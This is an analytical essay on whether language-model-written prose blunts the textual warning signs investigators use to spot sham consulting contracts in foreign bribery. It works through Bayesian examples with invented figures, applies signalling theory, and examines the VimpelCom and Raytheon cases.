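# Whether fluent language-model text weakens the warning signs in sham consulting paperwork

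## What sham consulting paperwork is and which warning signs it gives

Companies that bribe foreign officials often send the money through a consultant. The company signs a consulting contract and pays the consultant's invoices, and the consultant passes part of the fee to the official. A sham consultant is a person or company paid under a consulting contract for services nobody ever meant to perform. The paperwork usually consists of an agreement and invoices. It sometimes includes a deliverable, which is a report, study or presentation that the consultant hands over as proof of work. VimpelCom, a telecommunications company headquartered in the Netherlands, admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* that it used two fake consulting contracts to pay about $32 million to an Uzbek official.

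Investigators have long read consulting paperwork for signs that nobody did the work, such as boilerplate, copied passages, vague descriptions and contradictions. Language models, the software behind chatbots, can now write paperwork without most of those flaws for very little money. How much this hinders investigators depends on how strong the flaws were as evidence and on what else they can check.

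Hiring a consultant abroad is ordinary business. The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation behind the main anti-bribery treaty, gives market research, legal advice and after-sales service as honest reasons for it in *Typologies on the Role of Intermediaries in International Business Transactions* (2009), a study of closed bribery cases. Some countries also require a foreign company to have a local agent. But the OECD's *Foreign Bribery and the Role of Intermediaries, Managers and Gender* (2020) found intermediaries in 93 of 115 foreign bribery resolutions against companies (81%) between January 2014 and June 2018. Intermediaries can be distributors, subsidiaries or lawyers as well as consultants, so at most 81% of those cases involved a consultant.

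### How the money moves and what each paper does

In the simplest version, the official secretly controls the consultant. The consultant bills the company for fictitious services, and the company pays and records the payment as a consulting fee. The consultant keeps a percentage and passes the rest to the official, directly or through other companies. The OECD points out that this leaves no direct trace from the company to the official. Some schemes use a chain of consultants, in which the one nearest the official bills the next, and so on until the last one bills the company. Each additional consultant adds another agreement and another set of invoices.

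Each document helps the company answer a different question about the payment. The agreement, which states a service, a fee and a date, gives a reason for owing this person money. The invoice refers to the agreement and gives a reason for paying this amount now. The company can point to a deliverable as what it received or, if there is none, to a clause about advice and introductions. Consulting is such a common cover partly because advice and introductions leave nothing behind to inspect. *Potential Scheme*, a page on fictitious contractors in the investigators' guide of the International Anti-Corruption Resource Center (IACRC), notes that phantom firms often bill for consulting or other services that are hard to verify.

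Sham consulting contracts and invoices tend to describe the work in little detail. The OECD gives "conducting (market) research" as typical contract language, and some of the invoices it describes read simply "Fee". Siemens, the German engineering group, signed some of its consultancy agreements after it had already won the business. A few of its consultants did hand over work products, including a sham traffic study in a case about Russian officials.

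The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977 punishes both the bribe and the false record of it. Its anti-bribery provisions reach a payment to any person when the payer knows that some of the money will go to a foreign official, and awareness of a high probability generally counts as knowing. Its accounting provisions require companies with securities on US markets to keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail, so entering a bribe as a consulting fee is a violation in its own right, whatever the amount, as the U.S. Department of Justice and SEC's *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* explains. (The SEC, the Securities and Exchange Commission, polices listed companies.)

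A US prosecutor can therefore win a case on the sham agreement itself, without proving a particular bribe. In many other countries, according to the OECD, prosecutors have to prove the whole chain down to the official. US enforcement has been uneven lately. Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026) describes a four-month pause in criminal FCPA enforcement in 2025, on the president's orders, followed by new guidance and further prosecutions. As of mid-July 2026, the SEC had brought no new FCPA action that year, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026).

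### Who reads the papers

An invoice goes to accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers, where a clerk compares it with the contract or purchase order and looks for a record that the company received what it is paying for. For goods, that record comes from a warehouse, but for advice it normally comes from the manager who ordered it. In a bribery scheme, that manager may well be the person arranging the bribe. The clerk does not see what happens to the money after the company pays it.

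Compliance staff, whose job is to keep the company within the law, learn more about the consultant and less about the payment. Before the company hires a consultant, they may collect ownership papers, references, proof of experience and details of any ties to officials. Some companies also ask for regular activity reports during the contract. Much of this material comes from the consultant or from the commercial department that wants the consultant hired.

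External auditors check whether the accounts are right, using the ledger and a sample of the documents behind it. A fee supported by an agreement, an invoice and a report looks right to them. US rules forbid a company's officers to mislead auditors. Still, the OECD found that accountants or auditors played a part in 40 of its 115 cases, most commonly by giving the books an appearance of legality. Tax examiners see the same fee claimed as a deduction, and the OECD's *Bribery and Corruption Awareness Handbook for Tax Examiners and Tax Auditors* advises them to refer suspicions to law enforcement.

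Investigators can use evidence from outside the file. HKA's *Rooting out corruption on major capital projects* (2025), an article from a consultancy that does forensic work, describes them using bank statements, e-mails, phone messages, travel details and social media. Getting this evidence is usually their greatest difficulty, because the organisations and people under suspicion hold most of it. A court sees the evidence the parties present, often years later.

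Quite possibly, none of these people will read the deliverable. In IACRC's *Case Example of Fictitious Contractor*, an employee of an international donor invented a small consulting firm, awarded it a feasibility study on gas imports for almost $500,000, and assembled the study from material already to hand and passages off the internet. The copying was obvious once someone opened the report, but managers there did not typically ask to see such reports. The scheme came out when the employee's manager unexpectedly did so and noticed the very poor cut-and-paste. The employee was stealing from the donor rather than bribing anyone, but the paperwork served the same purpose.

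### Red flags, in the text and outside it

A red flag is an observable feature that is more common in corrupt arrangements than in honest ones. It calls for inquiry but proves nothing alone. HKA agrees and adds that some flags are stronger evidence than others. Corporate Compliance Insights' *The Master List of Third Party Corruption Red Flags* treats a flag as a reason to look at a consultant more closely, not as an automatic disqualification. A feature's likelihood ratio is how often it appears in sham files divided by how often it appears in genuine ones. This ratio determines how much the feature should change a reader's estimate of whether a file is a sham.

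A textual sign is a red flag visible in the wording of a document. There are four traditional ones:

- Boilerplate is standard wording that would fit any client and any project.
- Copied text is material from public sources or earlier reports that the consultant passes off as new work.
- A vague description puts a service in terms so general that nobody could later establish whether it took place.
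- A contradiction is a mismatch of dates, amounts or services, inside one document or between two, such as an invoice for work outside the contract.

All four appear in the IACRC guide. Its page on fictitious contractors lists "boilerplate" and copied work product. IACRC's *Potential Scheme* page on false, inflated and duplicate invoices lists blank fields, item descriptions without detail, and discrepancies between the contract, the receiving documents and the invoice. Its *Red Flag* page on questionable invoices adds invoices that nobody can match to a work product and invoices without a fold, since an invoice that was never mailed may have come straight from an employee's desk. E-mail has probably made the missing fold useless as a sign in most offices. Signs on the face of a document can become outdated because they depend on how people produce documents.

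Other warning signs concern money, people and events rather than text. Signs in the payment route include an offshore account, an account in another name or country, a request for cash, and an unusually large commission up front. Other signs suggest that the consultant can't do the job, such as an address that turns out to be a mail drop, or a shell company that hides its beneficial owner, the person who really owns or profits from it. The OECD reports that one Siemens consultant on a power plant project was in fact a clothing company. It is also a warning sign if nobody can locate the service or find a record of receiving it. The IACRC steps for testing this have little to do with prose. Investigators visit the firm's address unannounced, compare its phone number with those of project officials, and ask other suppliers in the trade whether they have heard of it. Reading the report also would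 not reveal a family or business tie to the official, or the official's insistence on one particular consultant, both of which are warning signs.

Published lists lean heavily towards signs outside the text. The U.S. Department of Justice and SEC give eight common red flags for third parties:

- excessive commissions
- unreasonably large discounts to distributors
- consulting agreements with only vaguely described services
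- a consultant in a different line of business
- a close association with the official
- a consultant who joined the deal at the official's request
- an offshore shell company
- payment to offshore accounts

Of these warning signs, only the vague agreement concerns a document's wording. The OECD lists twelve warning signs for companies choosing an intermediary. None concerns how well a document is written, and the closest is incomplete information. This is partly because a company that is still deciding whom to hire has no deliverable to examine. Counting the signs on a list is also a poor way to tell which ones catch people in practice. But even before chatbots, official advice never rested mainly on the prose. The US guide's second edition dates from July 2020, and the December 2024 addendum mentioned on the U.S. Department of Justice's *FCPA Resource Guide* page deals with officials who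 demand bribes.

### Honest files that look suspicious

Honest files contain plenty of repeated wording. Some companies make every intermediary sign a standard contract and, according to the OECD, do extra due diligence before accepting any change to its terms. At these companies, identical clauses across fifty agreements mean the control is working. Genuine reports also reuse method sections and disclaimers. Copying becomes suspicious when the client paid for original work, and a fair test is to remove the reused passages and check whether the rest still answers the client's question.

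A flexible contract can look vague, because nobody can list in advance every task in a two-year negotiation. Even "provide market intelligence", a phrase from the Siemens agreements, would not look odd in an honest contract. The difference is that a vague contract leaves no way to check performance. Companies in the OECD study handle uncertain work with a fee based on estimated cost and time, verifiable expenses, payments at agreed milestones and regular reviews. Even fairly specific wording does not show that the work was done. The oil-services company Baker Hughes allegedly hired one agent under a one-page agreement for "laboratory and field experiments", and there was no evidence that the agent carried out any.

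Telling a sham report from a poor but real one is harder, because some real consultants do bad work and paste from the internet. A sham differs in intent, because nobody meant the work to be done. The IACRC page on invoices suggests proving intent from altered documents, lies to investigators, or discrepancies between a contractor's internal time records and its bills. A pattern of similar "errors" in the contractor's favour helps to rebut the usual defence of honest mistake. The same page counts plagiarised work as evidence of fraudulent intent. That inference seems too quick, at least where bribery is suspected, because a lazy consultant with a real assignment may also plagiarise. Interviews, drafts and e-mails with the client would point to a real assignment that went badly.

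The opposite error is also possible, because some consultants do real work and also pay bribes. One example in the OECD study is a freight forwarder that moved goods for the oil-services firm Vetco and bribed Nigerian customs officials. A report on the real work could be original, detailed and true.

### Why fluent text has become cheap

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the word, or part of a word, that is likely to come next. It writes by repeatedly making this prediction and adding the result to the text. Further training gets it to follow instructions. Because the training text covers most kinds of business writing, the program can write pages about a particular industry in a particular country within minutes, for cents, and mostly in wording that matches no single source. "Specific" here means only that the text contains names, figures and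 local detail, some of which may be wrong and none of which requires a visit to the country. HKA discusses language models as a tool for investigators with many documents to review, but the person writing those documents can buy the same tool.

The old flaws probably came from saving effort. A report that no one needs is hardly worth a month of an analyst's time, so whoever has to produce it pastes something together. Once writing takes almost no effort, that reason for boilerplate, copying and vagueness disappears, and contradictions within the consultant's own papers become easier to avoid. But rewording the consultant's file does not change records that other people keep, such as the date of a bank transfer, so the file can still contradict them.

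## When a warning sign counts as evidence

A sign's likelihood ratio does not by itself tell a reviewer how likely the file on the desk is to be a sham. Bayes' rule, the standard theorem for revising a probability when new information arrives, gives that answer by combining the ratio with how common shams were to begin with. The rule is easiest to use with odds. If 2% of the files under review are sham (this share is the base rate), the odds on any one of them are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A sign then changes the odds like this:

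odds after finding the sign = odds before finding it × likelihood ratio

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers, since nobody seems to have counted these signs across a large set of consulting files. Suppose 200 of 10,000 files are sham, and a textual sign, such as a vague description of the services, appears in 60% of sham files and 10% of genuine ones. The sign is six times as common in sham files, but it appears in 120 of them and in 980 genuine files. Finding it therefore raises the probability that a file is sham from 2% to only 10.9%. Even before language models, a fairly good textual sign would have flagged mostly honest consultants.

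If sham consultants use language models and only 15% of their files still show the sign, while honest consultants write as before, the ratio falls to 1.5. Finding the sign then raises the probability that a file is a sham from 2% to only 3.0%.

A clean file also becomes less reassuring. Before language models, 40% of sham files and 90% of genuine ones lacked the sign, so its absence cut the probability that a file was a sham to 0.9%. With models, 85% of sham files lack it, and its absence leaves the probability at 1.9%, almost where it started. The number of sham files among the clean ones rises from 80 to 170. This may be the more damaging change, because most files are clean and reviewers tend to let them through.

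Rewording the paperwork does not weaken a warning sign in the payment route. Suppose payment to an account in an unrelated country occurs in 50% of sham files and 2% of genuine ones. The ratio is 25, and the probability that a flagged file is sham rises to 33.8%. About two out of three flagged files would still be genuine, but the reviewer would have 296 files to follow up, compared with 1,010 for the weakened textual sign.

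| Sign (invented numbers) | In sham files | In genuine files | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a sham if present | Probability of a sham if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual sign, before models | 60% | 10% | 6 | 10.9% | 0.9% |
| Textual sign, sham consultants use models | 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Payment sign | 50% | 2% | 25 | 33.8% | 1.0% |

If two signs occur independently, their ratios multiply. A file with both the payment sign and the old textual sign would have a 75% chance of being a sham, compared with 43% for the payment sign and the weakened textual sign. But multiplying is risky when the signs share a cause. Someone too lazy to describe the services probably also pasted the report together, so counting both flaws in full counts the laziness twice.

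The base rate matters as much as the ratio. When an investigator follows up a tip, 20% of the files may be sham. The weakened textual sign then raises the probability that a file is sham to 27%, and the payment sign raises it to 86%. The same flaw in an invoice can therefore justify an inquiry in an office where many files are sham, but not in one where few are.

Forensic scientists have argued for years about who should supply such ratios. *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory* (Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016) reports that the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommends the likelihood ratio for expressing the value of a finding. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific* (2024) dissents, arguing that no rule of logic obliges an expert to state an opinion in this form. It emphasizes validation data, meaning results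 from tests where the truth is known. Reviewers of consulting files have little such data. They know only about the shams that were caught, and if sloppy paperwork helped to catch them, it will look more typical of shams than it really is.

### When honest consultants use models too

The example unrealistically kept honest consultants' habits fixed. Their use of models changes the ratio's denominator, the share of genuine files with the sign. Suppose models removed the textual sign from honest files as thoroughly as from sham ones, so that it appeared in 15% of sham files and 2.5% of genuine ones. The ratio would return to 6, and the sign would be worth following up where it still appeared. But it would catch only 30 of the 200 sham files instead of 120, and a file without it would still have a 1.7% probability of being a sham.

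The effect of honest use probably differs from sign to sign:

- Vague descriptions should become rarer in genuine files, because a consultant who did the work can have a model expand rough notes into a full account. This raises the ratio.
- Copied text should also become rarer, as honest consultants have a model reword the background section they used to paste in. This too raises the ratio.
- Boilerplate may become more common. An honest consultant who accepts a model's first draft gets competent general prose that would suit many clients, and this lowers the ratio. If boilerplate appeared in 20% of genuine files and 15% of sham ones, the ratio would be 0.75 and boilerplate would be weak evidence of honesty.
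- Contradictions could go either way. A model can catch mismatched dates among an honest consultant's own papers, which raises the ratio for contradictions inside the file. Models also make things up, and an honest consultant who doesn't check the draft may hand over wrong names and dates. That lowers the ratio for contradictions between the file and outside records.

All of these are inferences from how people are likely to use the software. The one about boilerplate is the least certain, and it doesn't apply to contracts where the client supplies the clauses.

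### Why a sign has to cost more to fake than it gains

The worked example assumed that the payment sign would remain reliable. Whether it does depends on how hard it is for a sham consultant to look normal. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, studied a similar problem in hiring, asking what an employer can learn from an applicant's education when the employer cannot see how productive the applicant will be. He concluded that education distinguishes good applicants from bad ones only if good applicants can get it more easily. Otherwise everyone gets the same amount and the employer learns nothing from it.

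Spence's numerical example has two groups of workers. Group I workers are worth 1 to the employer and pay y for y units of education. Group II workers are worth 2 and pay y/2. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y* raises a worker's wage by 1. Group I workers would have to pay y* to reach the threshold, so they don't if y* is above 1. Group II workers would have to pay y*/2, so they do if y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. If both groups paid y, no threshold could sort them, because it would have to be both above 1 and below 1.

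A polished, specific report used to work a little like education in Spence's model. A consultant who had done the research could write it up from notes, while a sham consultant had to buy the content or invent it. Language models reduce the cost for both, so the report's value as evidence depends on whether a gap remains. If they cut the cost for both of Spence's groups to a tenth, thresholds between 10 and 20 would still separate them, and the reader could still tell real consultants from sham ones by asking for ten times as much. If they make the cost the same for both, even a very good report doesn't help the reader tell which kind of consultant produced it.

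Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, model a market in which workers can buy AI output that employers cannot tell from the workers' own. There is always an equilibrium in which employers still learn everyone's ability, because purchases by weaker workers push up the amount that stronger ones must submit. But if the output has no use except signalling, the strongest workers end up no better off than the weakest as AI becomes very cheap. Consulting reports seem closer to this last case. Clients do not respond to easier writing by demanding ever more impressive reports, and a report on work nobody needed has little value of its own. According to *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), employers on a freelancing platform paid extra for customised applications before language models and stopped afterwards.

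In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026), applicants can also offer hard evidence, such as a supervised work trial, which AI replaces less well. Cheap imitation can then lead able and less able applicants to submit identical evidence, but only once they have supplied all the hard evidence the institution can examine. Until then, an able applicant can stand out by supplying a little more. This suggests that a compliance department's capacity to examine hard evidence matters more than the standard it sets for documents. Vaccari also finds that greater capacity to verify can leave the reader less informed, because the AI provider responds by serving different customers. That result depends on a monopolist who designs and prices its product around the reader's checks. No chatbot company does this with bribery investigators in mind, so the result probably has little relevance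 here.

Reviewers get less feedback than the employers in Spence's model, who hire people, find out how productive they are and correct their beliefs about education. A reviewer who clears a well-written sham file usually never hears about it again, so an outdated belief about what good writing indicates can last a long time.

### From ability to honesty

Job applicants differ in ability, whereas consultants in a bribery case differ in whether they mean to do the work at all. Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta applied signalling theory to honesty in "Trust in Signs" (2001). Cook, in *Trust in Society*, the volume that contains their chapter, summarises its central idea. Before trusting someone, a person looks for signs of trustworthiness, and then faces a further problem, which is whether to trust the signs. A dishonest person who copies the signs is a mimic. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2013),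 in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, write the condition for keeping mimics out as an inequality:

what the dishonest gain by being trusted < cost of the signal < what the honest gain by being trusted

In their model, the signal costs everyone the same. It is worth sending for the honest because they expect repeated business, which is worth more to them than a single betrayal is to the dishonest. In bribery, the dishonest tend to have more to gain, because a sham contract often pays more than a genuine one for the same supposed service. This is why excessive commissions are a red flag. A signal that costs everyone the same can't keep the dishonest out under these conditions, so a reader needs evidence that is much harder for a sham consultant to produce than for a genuine one.

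An honest consultant may need no extra effort to produce evidence of real work. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2026) argues that animal signals are honest because animals lose more than they gain by deceiving, and that honest animals need not bear any extra burden. It rejects the long-held view that signals such as the peacock's train are reliable because they are burdensome. Applied to consultants, this theory removes any reason to be impressed by a report because it looks expensive. It also points to corroborating activity, the traces that real work leaves with other people and systems, such as meetings, travel, drafts and use of the result. A consultant who visited a power plant gets a gate record without extra effort, while one who never went would have to make the trip or get somebody to falsify the record.

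Demanding proof can also reduce trust. In Przepiorka and Diekmann's laboratory game in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland, the chance to send a signal did not raise trust overall, and it lowered trust under some conditions. They attributed this to the many players who behaved decently despite a short-term reason to cheat. Nearly everyone behind an ordinary set of consulting files is honest, so clients have little reason to ask for elaborate proof and consultants have little reason to keep it. A missing gate record is therefore weaker evidence against a consultant than a genuine one is in the consultant's favour.

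### What each sign requires the reader to compare

The cost of faking depends largely on what the reader compares the document with, and the signs can be sorted on that basis:

- **Properties of one text.** Boilerplate, vague descriptions, blank fields and internal contradictions are visible to a reader with a single document. A language model fixes them for next to nothing.
- **Agreement between texts.** An invoice can match or contradict its contract, and a report can match the invoice. Copied text belongs here too, because finding it takes a second document to compare with. Consistency is cheap when one person writes all the papers.
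- **Agreement between text and outside events.** This covers whether the meeting happened, whether the firm had anyone who could do the study, whether the client used it, and where the money went. Making the events fit the text costs more than making the text fit other text.

The last two differ in who keeps the records. A travel schedule that the consultant typed is just more text from the consultant. An airline's record of the flight is also text, but the consultant cannot edit it, so comparing the schedule with that record tests the schedule against an outside event.

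A document-quality check examines whether papers seem complete, specific, original and consistent, so it covers only the documents themselves and whether they agree with each other. Other checks are needed to test a file against outside events. A flow check traces where the money went, when, through which accounts and who benefited. A substance check examines whether the consultant could do the work and whether anyone did it.

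### Whether outside events can be faked

It is tempting to say that agreement with outside events cannot be faked. LABSS's *Signalling theory*, a page from an Italian research laboratory, comes close to this in its advice to believe only actions that would-be fakers could not take. Biologists do know of signals that strict. They call them indices, and Fraser explains that an animal without the relevant quality simply cannot give one. (Spence uses the same word for attributes a person cannot change.)

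Almost nothing about a consultant meets that standard. An authentic bank record of the company's payment may show only the first step, with several companies between that account and the official. A sham consultant can rent an office, hire staff and pay someone to write a real study. If enough sham consultants arranged normal-looking payments, the payment sign in the worked example might drop from 50% of sham files to 20%. The ratio would then be 10 and the probability after the sign 16.9%, half its earlier value but still well above any probability the textual sign produced.

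A lack of staff or travel counts as evidence because it is hard for a sham consultant to fix. Hiring people takes money out of the scheme and creates witnesses. Timing also helps the investigator, because a consultant can write a report the night before a review, but the staff and trips had to exist when the work supposedly took place. A consultant who claims to have attended a meeting at a hotel three years ago cannot add records of it to the hotel's files now without the hotel's help.

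Substance checks should work better against small and medium schemes than against the largest ones. Renting an office and paying two employees for a year could cost more than a small scheme brings in, but that expense is trivial compared with the roughly $32 million that VimpelCom paid through its fake contracts. The checks do not work at all against someone like the Vetco freight forwarder, whose services were real, so only the flow of money is left to test in such cases.

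Honest consultants can fail these checks too. A retired engineer who advises by telephone from home has no office, no staff and few travel records. If such people are common in a trade, signs of missing capacity will turn up in many genuine files, so their likelihood ratio will be low.

### Whether specific wording gives investigators more to check

Language models might even help investigators if they lead sham consultants to replace vague wording with specific wording, because the files would then contain more statements that someone could disprove. An invoice for "advisory services" asserts so little that it can hardly be false, whereas one for two days of meetings with named people in a named city makes several claims that a reviewer can check with those people. The argument has some support in theory. *Meaningful talk* (Streb and Torrens, 2010) models a market where sellers know more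 than buyers and finds that words become informative once misrepresentation is costly. The prospect of a check is one way to make it costly. Psychologists have also tested in experiments whether liars avoid checkable detail.

The argument works only if the new detail is about what the consultant did. A model can fill a study of gas imports with accurate public figures, and all of them would pass a check without showing that the consultant did any work. Somebody outside the scheme must also hold a true record to check the detail against, and the sham consultant must be unable to match that record easily. This last condition fails if the consultant happened to be in the city on other business and can cite the trip. False details must also be rarer in genuine files than in sham ones.

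Much depends on this last premise, as another set of invented numbers shows. Suppose 30% of the activity details in sham files are false, against 2% in genuine ones, and that errors are independent. A reviewer who checks five details finds at least one false one in 83% of sham files and 10% of genuine files, a ratio of nearly 9. If honest consultants let models introduce mistakes and their error rate rises to 10%, the reviewer finds an error in 41% of genuine files and the ratio falls to about 2. The reviewer would then need to distinguish errors such as a wrong street name from descriptions of meetings that nobody attended.

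The more serious objection is that nobody may check. In the IACRC case, the donor's managers usually did not open the reports they paid for. When no one follows up, specific wording removes a red flag without adding any risk for the sham consultant. Deterrence depends on the chance of exposure. If a scheme brings the consultant $500,000 and exposure would cost $2 million, the scheme pays as long as that chance stays below 25%, however the invoice is worded. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013), a game-theoretic study of impostors, reaches a similar conclusion. In equilibrium, the amount of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, and moderately accurate detection can keep it low even when the stakes are high. But a manager who arranged the bribe and also approves the invoice has no interest in catching the sham consultant.

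However, specific statements stay on file, so investigators can check them years later. If a tip or a bank inquiry leads them to the contract, they can compare each date and name with records that outsiders kept. A detailed false invoice is then worse for the company than a vague one, because an invented meeting is hard to explain as careless bookkeeping. But the detail helps investigators only after something else has drawn their attention to the file.

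## Case reports: what exposed sham consultants

Published bribery cases seldom reveal what first drew attention to the consultant's file. Many are settlements, such as deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors charge a company but put the case on hold for some years while it keeps certain promises. The company also admits to a statement of facts. Because prosecutors write that statement to support the charge, it is a good guide to the evidence that proved a scheme, but not to what made somebody suspicious.

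Copied text in a consultant's report can make a reader suspicious, or help investigators who already know about the scheme prove that nobody did the work. If a language model writes fluent new text instead, both the clue and the evidence could be lost. Losing the clue is worse, because prosecutors usually have other evidence but never see a scheme that nobody suspects.

The four cases below come from Uzbekistan (twice), Qatar and Angola. None of the files seems to have been written with a language model's help, so any claim about what better prose would have changed is an inference.

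### VimpelCom: copied reports and a hidden owner

VimpelCom paid $32 million under two fake consulting contracts, as part of more than $114 million in bribes to an Uzbek official. The money went to a Gibraltar company that the official secretly owned. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service, which investigated the same payments, identifies the company as Takilant. Its supposed sole owner and director was an associate of the official who was twenty years old when Takilant was incorporated in 2004.

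The first contract, for $2 million, began with a demand for money. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a VimpelCom executive reported in February 2008 that the "partner" wanted the sum under earlier verbal agreements. A company lawyer found the sum in a 2006 board presentation, alongside about nine kinds of possible services, and did not know whether the partner had to perform them all to be paid. Managers then drafted a consulting agreement with the official's representative. The services changed from draft to draft, and the final version covered only the documents needed to assign 24 radio channels to Unitel, VimpelCom's Uzbek subsidiary.

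The managers also discussed which part of the company should pay. One executive wrote in July 2008 that a Dutch entity had credit available but also "strict compliance", so they would need documents to prove that the consultant was providing services. This is rare evidence that the people arranging a bribe worried about a demand for paperwork. Language models have made such a demand easier to satisfy. It is unknown whether the Dutch entity would have accepted documents alone as proof.

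VimpelCom drafted Takilant's invoice itself, at the request of the official's representative, and also drafted the acceptance act, a certificate that the client has received the work. Both documents were falsely dated July 18, 2008, and the agreement was falsely dated June 30. On paper, Takilant had earned $2 million in 18 days, about $111,000 a day. Better prose would not have made that rate more believable. An earlier date on the agreement would have made the period of work more plausible, but it would have contradicted the managers' e-mails, which show them still working out in July how to pay.

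During an earlier background check, Takilant had also told VimpelCom that it was not considering any consulting agreement with them. Anyone who compared that answer with the 2008 contract would have seen the contradiction. Nobody reviewed the contract for FCPA compliance, and the earlier legal opinion on Takilant had expressly excluded consulting services.

The second consulting contract, in 2011, was the larger of the two, at $30 million. Its stated purpose was to help Unitel obtain 4G frequencies, which Unitel had no means of using at the time. The agreement described the services in detail, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service. Takilant was to advise on the legal framework and negotiate with Uzbek agencies. A reviewer who looked only for vague services, a traditional warning sign, would have passed the contract. Some of VimpelCom's false contracts even included clauses forbidding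 corrupt payments.

The payments followed very quickly:

- On September 19, 2011, the parties signed the agreement.
- On September 21, a VimpelCom subsidiary paid Takilant $20 million in advance.
- On October 18, the Uzbek regulator amended Unitel's licence, and Takilant's director sent VimpelCom a set of reports and presentations.
- On October 19, the subsidiary paid the remaining $10 million.

VimpelCom paid $30 million for reports it did not need, which were almost entirely plagiarised from Wikipedia, other internet sources and its own internal documents. Plagiarism this extensive is among the strongest textual warning signs, but there is no record that anybody at VimpelCom remarked on it at the time. The company paid two thirds of the fee before the reports arrived and the rest a day after. It would have paid on the same dates if a language model had written them.

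The recorded objections concerned the fee and Takilant's ownership, and they came before there were any reports to read. In August 2011, a consultant working as a senior VimpelCom executive, whom the U.S. Department of Justice calls "Witness", wrote to colleagues about being "very uncomfortable" with the deal. Witness could not see why VimpelCom was paying an agent to get the licence and paying the Uzbek government nothing, and refused to sign without full transparency about who owned Takilant and where the money went next. According to the Dutch prosecutors, a manager also wrote that the fee was out of proportion to other consulting fees.

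VimpelCom's lawyers answered that further checks were unnecessary and that the company would make sure Takilant did real work, but they did not follow this up properly. The witness eventually signed, adding by hand that the approval covered only one area of expertise. The witness then took the matter to top management, which left the contract in place. Several other executives also limited their approval or expressed reservations.

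An outside law firm examined Takilant, but managers who knew that the official owned it hid this from the firm and sent the ownership questionnaires to intermediaries instead of the registered owner. The firm's search still found public rumours that the Uzbek authorities controlled Takilant. In the summer of 2012, international news reports linked Takilant to the official. These reports may have helped start the investigation, but the prosecutors do not say so.

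VimpelCom also paid the official through companies that supposedly resold goods and services. An employee checked whether one reseller was a real business by visiting its office, and found a run-down house with no sign outside and no specialists inside. In February 2012, the employee complained of being forced to sign a resignation notice after reporting this. In May, managers got another reseller contract removed from an internal audit. People inside VimpelCom found several strong warning signs that did not depend on how the documents were written, but the managers running the scheme had enough authority to ignore them.

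### Raytheon: real studies by the wrong author

The defence company Raytheon paid nearly $2 million between 2014 and 2017 to two related Qatari companies for air defence studies. A senior officer in Qatar's air force was one of the companies' beneficial owners. Raytheon admitted in its agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) that one of its technical directors had prepared the studies for the Qatari companies to present as their own. Because the person who prepared the studies knew the subject, the case is a rough test of what good text conceals.

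The studies began as a request from the officer. In March 2012, he was about to sign an addition to a large air defence contract when he asked Raytheon to include some studies in it. Raytheon agreed the next day, and he signed. Two weeks later, the technical director e-mailed him a draft subcontract for the studies. It named a local company with ties to the officer, whose business was building villas. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of RTX Corporation* (2024), the people involved realised that this supplier was too obviously unqualified to pass Raytheon's background check. (RTX is now Raytheon's parent company.)

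Raytheon turned instead to a new consultancy that appeared in Qatar in May 2012. It had little or no commercial experience and no technical expertise. Raytheon employees first tried to engage it as a country representative, then classified it as a supplier because suppliers faced lighter checks. They also told the consultancy what to write about its history, staff and expertise, and much of this was false. The background check still revealed that a second Qatari officer was a shareholder, but Raytheon took no action.

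The Department of Justice's account of the bribery contains no criticism of how the studies were written, such as that they were thin, vague or copied. The SEC, however, notes that they closely resembled studies the technical director had outlined and drafted a year before the subcontract. This is a kind of copying, but only somebody with access to his earlier drafts could find it, and it mattered because it showed who had written the studies and when.

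The quality of the studies is uncertain. They were in Arabic, and the technical director was the only employee involved who was fluent in it. No colleague reviewed them, and Raytheon did not keep a copy. The studies were formally for the Qatari air force, where the officer who approved them also part-owned the consultancy. A competent author made little difference to detection because the only reader outside the scheme would have been a Raytheon colleague who couldn't read Arabic.

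The U.S. Department of Justice relies on other evidence, the simplest being that the Qatari companies did no work on the studies and bore no cost for them. The technical director started writing the first set in November 2013, three months before Raytheon placed the order. Employees then falsely certified that the consultancy had met its milestones, which triggered the payments.

The e-mails are the most vivid evidence. In October 2013, the technical director warned the consultancy's executive that a draft proposal couldn't go to Raytheon because his name was in it. The warning became evidence that the director had helped to write the proposal. In May 2014, a Raytheon manager asked why a status report left out the second and third studies. The executive replied that it was necessary to wait a couple of weeks because the first study had only just gone in, and spacing out the reports this way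 made the consultancy appear to be at work.

Specific details can be deliberately false. A Raytheon manager drafted an e-mail for the consultancy to send to Raytheon's purchasing staff, claiming that six to eight senior people would spend six months on the studies. The manager explained privately that the range was meant to make it hard for purchasing to work out a rate. Asking for the names of the six to eight people would have tested the claim. A language model could have written the claim and probably made up names, but it could not have provided real people to do the work.

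The officer's ownership of the consultancy also left traces. He corresponded with Raytheon under a relative's name, from an email address at the consultancy's domain. In August 2016, shortly after retiring from the air force, he used that address to send invoices and a form showing that he had approved, as the customer, the first study in the second set. The form looked in order, but it was damning because the same man was both customer and supplier.

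Raytheon also had an agent in Qatar, a cousin of the emir, whom it paid more than $30 million between 2007 and 2020. The SEC found that Raytheon could not establish what he did for the money, but did not find that he passed it to officials. From 2019, Raytheon required agents to file quarterly activity reports before it would pay them, but its own country manager wrote this agent's reports.

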